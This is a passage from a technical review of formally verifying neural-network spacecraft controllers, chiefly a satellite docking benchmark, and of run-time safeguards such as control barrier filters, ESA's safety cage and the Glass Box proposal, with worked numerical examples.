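The task is to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The quickest method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the lowest and highest value of each part of the network. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs at most 1, and y is at most 2. That bound is correct but too high to prove that y stays within 1.5. The first ReLU can reach 1 only when x₂ is 0, and the second only when x₂ is 1, so they can't both reach 1 at once.

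An exact method checks every combination of units being on (positive) or off (zero):

| Units on | Formula for y | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| First only | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| Second only | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is therefore 1, which proves the property with room to spare.

There are also methods between these two. One replaces each ReLU with a straight line that is never below it. For a number z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2, so

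y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + 0.5 ≤ 1.5

The x₂ terms cancel, which interval arithmetic could not take into account, so the bound is just low enough. Another method splits the range of inputs. Interval arithmetic then gives an upper bound of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 if x₂ is at most 0.5, and 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 if x₂ is at least 0.5. Branch and bound repeats this splitting, discarding the pieces already shown to satisfy the property.

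Exact methods become slow because every ReLU unit can double the number of cases. Two units have four combinations, 40 have about a trillion, and 512 have about 10¹⁵⁴. Programs can rule out most combinations without checking them one by one, but no known method is fast on every network. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) describe the resulting trade-off between exact encodings, which don't scale to large networks, and faster methods that pass bounds forward, which lose too much precision.

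Proofs are harder for a network that acts as a controller, because it runs again at every step of the flight. The most direct way to prove something about 50 steps is to chain together 50 copies of the network, with the motion model between them. For a network with 40 units, the proof then has to cover 2,000 units.

### The docking problem

Most of the proofs about spacecraft networks concern one benchmark, in which a 12 kg satellite approaches another in two dimensions. Its state consists of its position (x, y) relative to the target and its velocity (vₓ, v_y). A network chooses a thrust of up to 1 newton in either direction along each axis. The motion model is

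acceleration along x = 2n·v_y + 3n²·x + Fₓ/m

acceleration along y = −2n·vₓ + F_y/m

where m is the satellite's mass, F is the thrust, and n is 0.001027 radians per second, the rate at which the target circles the Earth. The terms with n account for orbital motion, which makes a satellite drift sideways as it approaches. The safety property is a speed limit that tightens near the target:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n × distance

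This allows a speed of about 0.22 metres per second at a distance of 10 metres. The liveness property is that the satellite eventually enters a square 0.7 metres wide around the target.

### A first attempt, and a redesigned network

In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) tried to prove liveness with k-induction. Ordinary induction shows that if a statement holds at one step, it holds at the next. K-induction uses a set number of steps, k, instead of one, so a proof can still work if the satellite briefly makes no progress.

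Distance is the obvious measure of progress, but the satellite sometimes moves away from the target before it approaches. The team therefore tried to prove that after k steps at least one of two sums has fallen by more than a small fixed amount:

|x| + |y|, or |vₓ| + |v_y|

If the first sum never fell, the second would have to keep falling by that amount. But a sum of speeds cannot drop below zero, so the first sum must eventually fall, which means the satellite must start moving toward the target.

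The proof failed on the benchmark's original design, which had two layers of 256 units. The checks took a long time, and in many regions the verification program found counterexamples for every k it tried. In one counterexample, the satellite started almost at rest about 0.74 metres from the target, moved steadily away, and turned back only after many steps.

The team then redesigned the controller so that it would be easier to verify, and retrained it.

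| | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 2 layers of 256 units | 2 layers of 20 units |
| Function in each unit | tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve | ReLU |
| Inputs | position, velocity, speed and speed limit | position and velocity |
| Farthest starting distance in training | 150 m | 5 m |
| Distance used in the reward | straight-line distance | \|x\| + \|y\| |

The new network has about 560 weights, compared with roughly 68,000 in the original. The new reward uses the proof's distance measure and encouraged nearly straight flight to the target.

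This time the proof worked for all positions within 25 metres of the target and all velocities up to 0.2 metres per second, measured along each axis. Mandal and colleagues divided this range into 71 regions and checked each with Marabou, a program for verifying neural networks. The number of steps needed ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. Half of the regions took less than two seconds, but the slowest took 72 minutes. The successful checks took 194 seconds on average, or about 3.8 hours in total. Regions near the target were the hardest to verify.

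The proof covers distances well beyond the 5 metres used in training, which is an advantage over testing on familiar cases. But it doesn't show that the satellite docks, because a satellite that starts moving toward the target could still turn away. To rule this out, engineers would also have to prove that a satellite already moving toward the target keeps getting closer, which the team left to future work. The proof also applies only while the satellite stays within the range of positions and speeds that the team checked.

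### Docking with Lyapunov barrier certificates

Much of the same team developed a second method at the same time and posted it first, in May 2024. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) proved both that the spacecraft would dock and that it would obey the speed limit.

A Lyapunov function works like the height of a ball rolling down into a bowl. If the height falls at every step and has a lowest value, the ball must reach the bottom. A barrier function marks off unsafe states behind a wall that the system can never climb. A Lyapunov barrier certificate combines the two in one function V, which gives a number for every state and satisfies three conditions:

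V ≤ β for every starting state

V ≥ α for every unsafe state, where α is greater than β

V falls by at least ε at every step, from any state outside the goal where V ≤ β

The satellite starts with V at or below β. Since V only falls, it can never rise to α, so the satellite never enters an unsafe state. V also cannot fall forever, so the satellite must reach the goal. Marabou has to check only one step at a time, so there is no need to chain together 50 copies of the network.

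The certificate was a neural network with two layers of 30 units, and the controller had two layers of 20. The team trained them together, then used Marabou to search for any state that violated a condition. Whenever it found one, they added nearby states to the training data and trained again, until Marabou found no more counterexamples or 12 hours had passed.

Early simulations showed why it would be difficult to prove both properties. The team trained networks of various sizes without certificates and ran each 4,000 times. Most docked in nearly every run, taking about 50 to 60 steps on average, but how often they kept to the speed limit varied widely. A network with two layers of 32 units kept to it in 5% of runs, while one with two layers of 64 did so in every run.

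Two changes made the proof easier. Filtering sets V by hand in the goal and unsafe regions, so the network doesn't have to learn it there. Composition builds the proof outward in stages. One controller and certificate cover a small area around the target. The next controller only has to bring the satellite into that area, where the first certificate guarantees docking. The table shows how many of five attempts produced a complete proof. For composed certificates, it counts attempts at the final stage.

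| Starting area, along each axis | Ordinary certificate | Filtered | Filtered and composed |
|---|---|---|---|
| within 1 m | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not tried |
| within 2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | not tried |
| within 3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| within 5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| within 11 m | not tried | not tried | 5 of 5 |

The largest proof used five controllers and five certificates. It shows that a satellite starting at rest anywhere within 11 metres of the target along each axis will reach the docking square without breaking the speed limit or going beyond 12 metres along either axis. Training and verification took about 5.7 hours on eight-core processors, counting only the fastest successful attempt at each stage. Three of the five attempts at the first stage failed.

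The proof guarantees docking but sets no useful deadline. Mandal and colleagues required V to fall by only 0.0000001 per step from a starting value of at most 1. If V never falls below −10, the value they assigned to the goal, a single certificate guarantees arrival within

(1 + 10) / 0.0000001 = 110 million steps

At one step per second, that is about three and a half years. The simulations suggest that docking would take about a minute, but the proof doesn't show this. For a mission with limited fuel, the proof would have to guarantee a much larger fall per step, which would be harder.

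### Have later methods gone further?

The US Air Force Research Laboratory's programme on trustworthy satellite autonomy, STARS, supported this kind of work. In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025) call the docking proofs state of the art but say they also show that current methods work only for systems with few inputs and outputs and fairly simple motion.

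Results from September 2026 support that assessment. Akinwande and colleagues tested six verification tools on 12 control problems, including satellite docking over 40 steps with a network of the original size. On the docking problem, four tools gave inconclusive results and the other two could not handle it. An inconclusive result means that the tool's bounds were too loose to determine whether the network was safe.

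These tools use reachability analysis. They start with a set of possible states, calculate a set that contains every possible next state, and repeat. Each calculation adds some states that the system can't reach. For example, if the true states lie along a diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and a tool can store only boxes aligned with the axes, it has to keep the entire unit square. The next step then starts from all those extra states.

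Mandal and colleagues had similar trouble with reachability methods on the small docking network. In one attempt, they divided positions and velocities into cells and worked out which cells the satellite could reach from each. The map contained loops and, from every cell, a route out of the area. They couldn't rule out these routes, although many were spurious. Two moves between cells may each be possible from some state even if no single flight can make both.

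CLIPPER, a new tool from Akinwande and colleagues, reduces the slack by applying straight-line bounds to the network and the motion model together, then splitting wherever the bounds are too loose. It verified six of the eight problems in which the required property appeared to hold, including a 30-step attitude-control problem with six state variables, which took 3.5 seconds. It could not verify the other two, which were docking and a quadrotor drone with 12 state variables.

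The drone is more like a lander, because both move and rotate in three dimensions. No tool verified the drone over 50 steps, which would be only ten seconds of flight for Gaudet and colleagues' Mars landing network.

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) studies a different docking system, in which a conventional controller issues the main command and a neural network adds a correction. This design may be easier to analyse because engineers already have good methods for the conventional part, but results for the combined system don't apply to a network that controls the satellite alone.

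### Error bounds for guidance networks

Researchers at ESA have taken a less strict approach to the guidance networks that imitate optimal landings. In *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks*, Origer, Izzo and colleagues (2024) start from the kind of requirement an engineer might write. A network with 2,500 weights must bring a spacecraft to 1 km above the asteroid Psyche at no more than 15 metres per second in at least 95% of cases, when the spacecraft's mass may be up to 5% higher or lower than expected.

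They calculate how an initial error changes the state at the moment the spacecraft reaches that altitude. For an error δ in the mass, each component of the velocity becomes a polynomial:

v ≈ v₀ + a₁δ + a₂δ² + … + a₈δ⁸

Here v₀ is the velocity with no error, and the coefficients come from the network and the equations of motion. With the polynomial, the team can calculate the average velocity and its spread without simulating thousands of flights. They found the network met the speed limit in 98% of cases.

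This is a useful estimate, but not a proof like the docking results. The polynomial is reliable only for errors up to a certain size, which the team could only approximate because it cut the polynomial off at the eighth power. These size limits also apply to one variable at a time, not to simultaneous errors in mass, position and speed. In the last step, the team assumed the velocities follow a bell curve and drew random samples from it. A mass error that never exceeds 5% doesn't generally produce a bell curve, so the true share could be higher or lower than 98%.

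Origer and colleagues also tested each variable with 10,000 random errors, and the network handled larger errors than the polynomials could cover. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the kind of simulation they hoped to rely on less.

*High-order expansion of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations flows* (2025) applies similar mathematics to a comet landing, but with errors in more than one variable. With position errors of up to 25 metres and mass errors of up to 0.1 kg, the spacecraft's speed at an altitude of 250 metres was below 0.23 metres per second in 99.76% of cases. Both results stop well above the surface, so neither covers touchdown.

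Another approach puts bounds on the probability that a property holds. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) applies this to a network that lands a simulated rocket stage on a platform at sea. The network has nine inputs and five layers of 20 units. One property requires the network to angle the main engine or fire a side thruster in a specified direction when the rocket is tilted by 6 to 20 degrees. Like the throttle example above, this property concerns a single command, so even a probability of 100% would not show that the rocket lands upright.

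### Proofs about what a camera shows

All the networks above receive positions and speeds as numbers. A proof about a camera-based network also needs a formula for the image the camera would produce from each position. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) gives such a formula for aircraft approaching a runway.

They could do so because a runway's two edges are straight lines of known length, a known distance apart. The model camera produces a 16-by-16-pixel image in which a pixel is white if a runway edge crosses it and black otherwise. Santa Cruz and Shoukry described the aircraft's position by where the ends of the runway appear in the image. This removes the nonlinear equations of perspective and leaves linear calculations that ReLU units can reproduce exactly.

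They built the camera model as a neural network with weights set by hand and attached it to the controller, which had two layers of 128 units. The combined network takes the aircraft's position and returns a steering command, so an ordinary verification program can check it.

The team then divided the possible positions into 16³ = 4,096 regions. They worked out how much the controller's commands could vary within a region without the aircraft entering an unsafe state. A verification program then checked whether the commands stayed within that limit. Each region took 76 seconds on average, so checking all 4,096 would take about three and a half days.

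Santa Cruz and Shoukry report that the network satisfied the safety property, but the conditions were narrow. The aircraft flew at constant speed, always in line with the runway, and the safety check covered only the next 20 steps, or two seconds of flight. They acknowledge that the method ignores image noise and wind, and that it becomes much slower with more pixels. The camera model needs 68 units per pixel for each runway edge, or about 17,000 for the small image. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels would need about 71 million.

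In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) object that engineers have to rebuild such a camera model for every new system. They are also sceptical of the alternative, a neural network that generates images from positions, because the proof then depends on whether the generated images match real ones.

Their own method trains small controllers that use positions and speeds to imitate the camera-based one. A verification program calculates where the small controllers could take the system, and the team then widens that range to allow for differences from the original. To decide how much to widen it, they run both kinds of controller from k random starting points, record the largest difference in each run, and sort these differences. For a failure probability of a, they use the difference ranked

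r = (k + 1) × (1 − a), rounded up

With 99 runs and a failure probability of 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest difference. In a new run from a random starting point, the difference has at least a 95% chance of staying within that bound. A failure probability of one in 1,000 would take at least 999 runs.

Geng and colleagues tested the method on three standard control exercises, including balancing a pole on a cart, but did not apply it to a spacecraft. The guarantee also holds only if new images come from the same conditions as the test runs, so it would not hold on the Moon if the Sun were lower than in those runs.

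### Why "safe terrain" and "real fault" are hard to define

The docking proofs concern properties that can be written in one line, such as a speed limit. To prove that a network detects faults or landing hazards correctly, engineers would first have to define "real fault" or "safe terrain" in terms of the network's inputs.

Engineers could define safe terrain on an elevation map as ground with a slope below a set limit and no rock taller than the clearance under the lander. In principle, they could try to prove that a network never accepts a cell that breaks these rules. But the rules have to describe the true ground, while a network like Tomita and colleagues' receives only noisy measurements of it. A safe surface and one with a dangerously tall rock can produce the same measurements, and no network can then label both correctly. Engineers would therefore also have to state how much noise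 the sensor may have and which kinds of ground are possible.

In a camera image, there isn't even a formula to start from, because a rock, unlike a runway, has no fixed shape or appearance.

Faults are hard to define because the same telemetry can be normal or a fault depending on what operators intended, as with commanded and uncommanded resets. A definition also has to cover failures that nobody has seen. If engineers could write down every pattern that counts as a fault, they could program those rules directly and would have less need for a learned detector.

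They can still prove narrower properties. One is robustness, which means that if a network correctly rejects a particular crater, changing every height by up to 1 centimetre doesn't make the network accept it. Another is a minimum standard for a fault detector, such as raising an alarm whenever a wheel's current stays above 1 ampere for five seconds. Proving this would show that the network is at least as sensitive as the limit check it replaces, but wouldn't cover the subtler faults that the network is meant to catch.

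### What a proof leaves out

A proof applies to the system its equations describe, and a real spacecraft differs from that system in several ways. In the docking model, the satellite is a point that moves in a plane and cannot rotate, whereas a real satellite also has to turn to line up with its target. The modeled satellite's mass stays at 12 kg however much fuel it burns, and its thrusters always do exactly what the network commands.

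A failed thruster shows how much this matters. One newton changes the speed of a 12 kg satellite by

1 / 12 = 0.083 metres per second

every second. If a thruster stuck at full power, a satellite at rest would exceed the speed limit within three seconds, anywhere in the area that the proof covers. The proof would still be correct, but it would no longer describe that satellite.

The proof also assumes that the network receives the exact position and velocity. The docking square extends only 0.35 metres from the target along each axis, so with a position error of half a metre, the satellite could be outside the square when the position given to the network is inside it.

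Engineers can include such errors in a proof by widening the set of inputs, but this makes the bounds looser. In the two-unit example, if each input can be wrong by up to 0.1, the network receives values between −0.1 and 1.1. The true maximum of y rises from 1 to 1.2. The straight-line bound rises from 1.5 to 1.8, so that method can no longer prove that y never exceeds 1.5, even though this is still true. Akinwande and colleagues' equations already include a term for bounded disturbances, so the main obstacle is the extra computation and loss of precision.

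The proof covers only the exact weights the program checked, so it no longer applies after a bit flip, and engineers would have to repeat it after compressing or retraining the network. The docking certificate guarantees only that its value falls by one ten-millionth per step, so a slight change in the thrust commands could invalidate it.

They can check some of the other assumptions in flight. If full thrust changes the docking satellite's speed by much more or less than 0.083 metres per second each second, its mass or thrusters no longer match the model, so the proof doesn't apply any more.

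## Can conventional software keep a learned controller safe?

Conventional software can keep a learned controller safe if engineers can express the danger as a limit on something the spacecraft measures, and if the spacecraft always has a safe command available. Both conditions hold for a docking speed limit, but neither holds when a lander's sensors have missed a rock.

Run-time assurance checks the commands a learned controller issues without analyzing the network that produces them. The safeguard therefore works the same way with a network of any size, whereas the docking proofs cover only small networks with fixed weights. It also keeps working after engineers retrain the network or radiation flips one of the network's bits, as long as the safeguard itself is intact.

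### From a proposed command to a safe one

In every control cycle, the learned controller reads the spacecraft's state and proposes a command. A monitor uses a model of the spacecraft's motion to predict the result of that command. If the predicted result is safe, the command goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the safeguard replaces it.

Engineers define a safe set, which contains only states from which the spacecraft can stay within its limits. A satellite 1 metre from its target and closing at 2 metres per second is outside this set because it can no longer stop in time, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. An explicit safeguard tests whether a state is in the safe set with a formula that engineers worked out in advance. An implicit safeguard simulates the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state and checks the whole path, which takes more computing.

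Two common ways to replace an unsafe command are filtering and switching. Filtering makes the smallest change to the learned controller's command that satisfies every limit. Switching hands control to a simpler backup controller, such as one that brakes to a stop. Hobbs and colleagues describe today's safe mode as a rudimentary form of run-time assurance.

Filters usually rely on a control barrier function, h, which is zero or positive in safe states and negative in all others. From every safe state, the spacecraft must have an available command that satisfies

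rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that equals zero when h is zero and increases with h. Well inside the limit, h may fall quickly. As h nears zero, the permitted rate of fall shrinks to zero, so h never becomes negative.

### Stopping before an obstacle

Suppose a satellite has an obstacle 10 metres ahead and can brake at 0.05 metres per second squared. The highest closing speed from which it can still stop is

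√(2 × braking × distance) = √(2 × 0.05 × 10) = 1 metre per second

The barrier function is this limit minus the actual speed v:

h = √(2ad) − v

where a is the braking and d the distance. The collision limit used by Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance*, has the same form. If engineers choose α(h) = 0.1h and ignore orbital drift, the acceleration u toward the obstacle must satisfy

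u ≤ 0.1h − av/√(2ad)

The table shows what the filter does at 10 metres if the learned controller proposes accelerating at 0.03 metres per second squared. Negative numbers mean braking.

| Closing speed (m/s) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | Command after filtering (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.03 (unchanged) |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.8 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 1.0 | −0.05 | −0.05 (full braking) |

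A switching safeguard would act later. At 0.8 metres per second, a monitor that checks one second ahead would still classify the proposed command as safe. It would allow two more seconds of acceleration, then brake fully.

Both methods depend on the range sensor. If the sensor can read 2 metres too long, an obstacle measured at 10 metres could be only 8 metres away, and the highest safe speed falls to √(2 × 0.05 × 8) = 0.89 metres per second. A safeguard that ignored this error could let the satellite approach at 1 metre per second, and the satellite would then hit the obstacle at 0.45 metres per second even with full braking.

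The thrusters matter just as much. If they delivered only half the expected braking, the satellite would need 20 metres to stop from 1 metre per second and would hit the obstacle at 0.71 metres per second. Engineers can lower the speed limit to allow for a known range of errors, but no margin can compensate for a thruster that stops working.

The forces on the spacecraft may also be uncertain. *Safe Position and Attitude Control for Landing on Small Celestial Bodies* (2026) applies filtering to landings where gravity is not known exactly. Its ideal barrier functions contain the unknown term, so a spacecraft can't calculate them directly.

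### What the STARS programme built

STARS, the US Air Force Research Laboratory programme behind much of the docking work, spent three years combining learned controllers with run-time safeguards. Its simulated satellites inspected or docked with another spacecraft. The team also built an interface for operators and a laboratory where drones fly scaled-down versions of satellite paths.

Hobbs and colleagues write that the safeguard enforces 14 constraints at once, although their list contains 11. A satellite must keep a safe distance from others, slow down as it approaches, stay within range of its target and keep sensitive instruments pointed away from the Sun. Other constraints cover speed, rotation, temperature, battery charge, communication and fuel. The team used filtering for most constraints and switching for those that did not fit a barrier function, such as the fuel limit.

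One constraint deals with the failed thruster in the example above. It allows only paths on which the satellite would stay clear of its target for an extended time without thrust. Some elliptical paths around the target meet this condition and use no fuel, so they are also good paths to wait on.

In the drone laboratory, the learned controller and its filter performed the task within their limits despite real disturbances. At the Georgia Institute of Technology, a person with a joystick stood in for the untrusted controller, and the safeguard kept a sensor from pointing into a forbidden region. The joystick test illustrates the method's main advantage, that the safeguard doesn't depend on where the command came from.

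Operators can use the interface to rank the constraints, change their values or turn them off. This helps when two constraints conflict, but a hurried operator could disable the one that matters. The team left a study with experienced spacecraft operators to future work.

### Training with the safeguard on

Engineers can also run the safeguard during training, so that the network never experiences a crash. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) studied whether this helps. They trained 880 networks to balance a pendulum or to dock in two or three dimensions, then tested each one with the safeguard on and off.

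The table shows how often networks docked after training with an implicit switching safeguard. Some networks lost a small amount of reward whenever the safeguard stepped in. Each figure is an average over ten networks.

| Task and training | Safeguard on | Safeguard off |
|---|---|---|
| 2D docking, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| 2D docking, penalty | 73% | 46% |
| 3D docking, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
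| 3D docking, penalty | 89% | 92% |

Some networks had come to depend on the safeguard. The penalty helped, but it did not remove the dependence in two dimensions. Results also varied widely among networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

Success rates can hide the problem. In the two-dimensional case with an explicit switching safeguard, networks trained without the penalty docked in 83% of runs when the team turned the safeguard off, but they broke a limit on an average of 155 of about 230 steps. Networks trained with the penalty docked in 89% of runs and broke a limit on about one step per run.

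The team also tried training the network on the safeguard's replacement commands as if they were its own. Networks trained this way with the same explicit safeguard never docked. Overall, Hamilton and colleagues found that a well-designed reward mattered more than safe training. Networks trained without a safeguard, but with a penalty for breaking limits, were consistently among the best.

Newer results from outside spaceflight support the safeguard more strongly. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains controllers for a pendulum, a pole on a cart and a quadrotor drone that also choose how long to wait between commands. Removing the safeguard and its penalty shortened the average wait on all three tasks. One measure of how far the system strayed roughly doubled for the cart and tripled for the drone. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, because a controller can perform better with a safeguard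 and still depend on it.

A network's dependence on its safeguard does little harm while the safeguard is running. It becomes a problem if engineers count the two as separate layers of protection, because the network may be unsafe in the situations where the safeguard usually takes over. Lu and colleagues argue that studies should state what safety supervision a learned controller had and how much authority it was given. It would also help to report how many times the safeguard intervened.

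### Is it fast enough?

A safeguard is useful only if it finishes before the spacecraft needs the command. Dunlap and colleagues estimate that their inspection task needs at most ten commands a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds for each. They tested three commercial processor boards and one radiation-tolerant processor. The table gives the combined run times of the network and filter on the radiation-tolerant processor.

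| Filter | Typical time | Longest observed |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.14–0.15 ms | 2.0 ms |
| Implicit, 2 predicted states | 0.5–0.6 ms | 1.2 ms |
| Implicit, 20 predicted states | 5.2–5.6 ms | 9.8 ms |
| Discrete | 3.7–12.8 ms | 60,000 ms |

The discrete filter calculates the state at the next time step and usually needs a slower kind of solver. Its longest runs reached the team's 60-second cutoff. A satellite closing at 1 metre per second would cover 60 metres in that time. Dunlap and colleagues expect a better-tuned solver would help, but they recommend the explicit filter.

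They conclude that every filter except the discrete one can run ten times a second, but their measurements don't quite support this. The explicit filter once took 148 milliseconds on one commercial board, and an implicit filter took 543 milliseconds on another, both over the 100 milliseconds available for each run. Hobbs and colleagues later wrote that the longest times for most filters were well below 2 milliseconds, but even typical runs of the explicit filter took 2.4 to 6.9 milliseconds on the commercial boards.

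The explicit filter still looks practical. A spacecraft moving at 1 metre per second travels about 15 centimetres during a 148-millisecond delay, and engineers can add that distance to the safety margin. But the longest delay observed in a test is not a guaranteed maximum, and the team did not test the slower radiation-hardened processors that long missions often need.

### The European safety cage

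ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024), which gives guidance rather than requirements, describes a broader version of the same idea, called a "safety cage". This is a set of rules around a learned model that blocks every path to a catastrophic state. The cage intervenes in warning states, which lie between the safe and catastrophic ones. It can prevent a change, such as a rise in pipe pressure above the limit, or force one, such as a manoeuvre away from a target.

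Engineers begin by listing how the model could fail and what each failure would do to the spacecraft. For each failure, they look for the intervention that limits the model least. The restrictions must be tight enough to block dangerous outputs without removing the benefit of using a learned model.

The handbook's main example is a learned model that estimates a lander's distance from the Moon's surface in order to time the braking burn. Braking too early wastes fuel, and braking too late causes a crash. Engineers could add a second or third lidar and take a vote, or run a conventional distance calculation alongside the model. A "referee" would choose between the estimates, giving the conventional one more weight as the lander nears the surface, where a mistake would be most dangerous.

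In a second example, a spacecraft uses a learned image-recognition system to estimate its distance from a target. A Kalman filter, a standard method that combines a motion model with measurements, calculates the range in which the distance should lie. If the learned estimate falls outside that range, the spacecraft can rely on other sensors or move away. The check is much stronger if the filter also uses those other sensors, because a filter given only the learned estimates could drift along with them.

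ECSS recommends building the cage from conventional components: "Do not mitigate ML with more ML". It also warns that reaction time must drive the design, and that switching to a backup can itself take the spacecraft through unsafe states. For example, a backup that takes over a steeply tilted lander must first turn it upright. Until it does, part of the thrust pushes sideways instead of slowing the fall.

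### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A safeguard that checks only commands can't detect inputs unlike the network's training data. The handbook therefore suggests a distribution check, which compares each input with the training data and switches to a conventional method if they differ too much. For a guidance network, this could simply mean checking that position, speed and mass lie within the ranges used in training. Images are harder to check because two pictures can differ in almost every pixel and still show the same kind of ground.

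Another approach is to monitor the network's internal values. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a watchdog called BetterNet, a statistical model fitted to simulation data. It uses the values passed between the network's layers to predict how well the network will perform. It also gives an outlier score, which rises when the situation differs from the simulations.

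The team ran it on flight data from a CubeSat that used a network to choose where to point. The satellite had to point within 30 degrees of its target direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite missed its pointing requirement at about 1,250 seconds.

The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the watchdog can detect an unfamiliar input. The outlier score stayed low throughout because the simulations had covered similar situations. The network had correctly turned away from the target to avoid the Sun, so switching to a backup at the first warning would have interrupted a sensible manoeuvre. One flight sequence also gives no useful estimate of how often the watchdog would miss a real problem.

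False alarms are a problem here too, because at five inputs a second, a rate of one in 1,000 means one about every three minutes. A watchdog like BetterNet is also hard to reconcile with the European advice against guarding one learned model with another. It seems safer to let such a monitor switch the spacecraft to a more cautious mode while conventional limits remain in force.

### Glass Box

Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav (2026), in *Glass Box at Orbit*, propose a safeguard for CubeSats that run AI without constant contact with the ground. Glass Box, published in June, checks each proposed action against six rules:

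- The action must leave at least 0.5 watts of spare power.
- The temperature must be between −20 °C and 70 °C.
- The probability of a collision must be below one in 10,000.
- The battery must be more than 20% charged.
- The radiation risk must be below a set level.
- The model's uncertainty must be below a set level.

Glass Box approves the action, flags it and substitutes a safe default, or blocks it. Seven more rules cover sequences of events. One requires the satellite to report any flagged anomaly within two orbits, and another keeps it in safe mode until its recovery is confirmed. Barma and colleagues report using two standard verification programs to check these rules against the other six.

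The test consists of one worked example. A satellite is three minutes from entering Earth's shadow, with 4.20 watts of solar power and a load of 3.70 watts. The AI proposes analysing an image for wildfires, which would take another 0.52 watts:

4.20 − (3.70 + 0.52) = −0.02 watts

The action fails the power rule, so Glass Box flags it and postpones it six minutes. The eclipse starts in three minutes and would typically last about half an hour in such an orbit, so the postponed analysis would run in the dark, although Barma and colleagues describe the delay as waiting for sunlight after the eclipse. They expect solar power to recover to more than 4.5 watts, but at 4.5 watts the margin would be 0.28 watts, below the required 0.5.

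A more fundamental weakness is that the rules for temperature and battery charge check only the current state, not how the action would change it. A satellite with 21% charge could pass the battery rule and then drain its battery below 20% while carrying out the approved action. A control barrier function avoids this by restricting how fast the spacecraft's state may approach the safety limit.

Barma and colleagues also argue that checking time doesn't depend on the size of the AI model. This is true of the comparisons, but the uncertainty rule needs 20 runs of the model, which take longer if the model is larger. The researchers acknowledge that their results come from analysis and simulation, without hardware measurements. Glass Box is therefore a design proposal, and a useful test would count how many dangerous actions and how many harmless ones it blocks.

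### Docking and pointing

Run-time assurance suits docking well because engineers can write the limits in terms of position and speed, the equations of motion are well known, and the satellite can usually stop or back away. *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (Meinert, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a spacecraft that grasps a tumbling target with a robotic arm. Separate filters correct the commands for the spacecraft's position, its orientation and the arm. Each filter passes its corrected command to the next, so the arm's filter can allow for the spacecraft's movement. The filters kept the operation safe in simulations with various tumbling rates.

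Pointing limits can also be checked without the learned model, because a Sun sensor or a star tracker (a camera that works out the spacecraft's orientation from the stars) can show where an instrument is aimed. In both cases the safeguard protects the spacecraft but doesn't guarantee success. If a poor controller keeps proposing unsafe approaches, the satellite may hover near its target until it runs low on fuel.

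### Fault recovery

For fault recovery, the method works if a conventional fallback exists. In Astrone KI, the conventional checks catch some faults that the network misses, but they can't override its false alarms. A safety cage could block the most harmful responses to those alarms. For example, it could keep a reaction wheel on if switching it off would leave fewer than three working wheels, unless a conventional check also detects a fault in that wheel.

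The safeguard limits the damage from a wrong diagnosis but can't correct the diagnosis. A fault may also make the safeguard's model wrong. If a reaction wheel has lost 40% of its torque, a filter that assumes full torque will predict the wrong motion. Engineers therefore need to base the backup on equipment that the suspected fault doesn't affect, as safe mode does when it uses thrusters after a wheel failure.

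### Landing

A safeguard can enforce a lander's speed limit with the same formula as for docking. A lander that can decelerate at 2 metres per second squared, after allowing for gravity, must descend no faster than 20 metres per second at an altitude of 100 metres. The difficulty is deciding what to do if the lander has already exceeded the limit.

*Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck* (2026) deals with this problem for drones. A learned descent can leave a drone without room to slow down, so the method uses a barrier function as an abort test. If the descent needs more braking than the drone is producing, the drone aborts the landing. A lunar lander may not have the fuel to climb and try again as a drone can.

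The monitor is least effective against errors in hazard detection. If a network mistakes a boulder for flat ground, the command to land there breaks no limit on speed, tilt or fuel, so the monitor could stop it only by detecting the boulder independently.

Even a correct warning may come too late. A lunar lander that tilts by 10 degrees while supporting its own weight accelerates sideways at about 0.29 metres per second squared. If it spends half the remaining time speeding up and half slowing down, it can move

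0.29 × time² / 4

That is about 29 metres with 20 seconds left, 7 metres with 10 seconds left and less than 2 metres with 5 seconds left. These figures leave out the time needed to tilt and straighten up. A late override could therefore turn a landing near a rock into one with too much tilt or sideways speed, so continuing may be safer.

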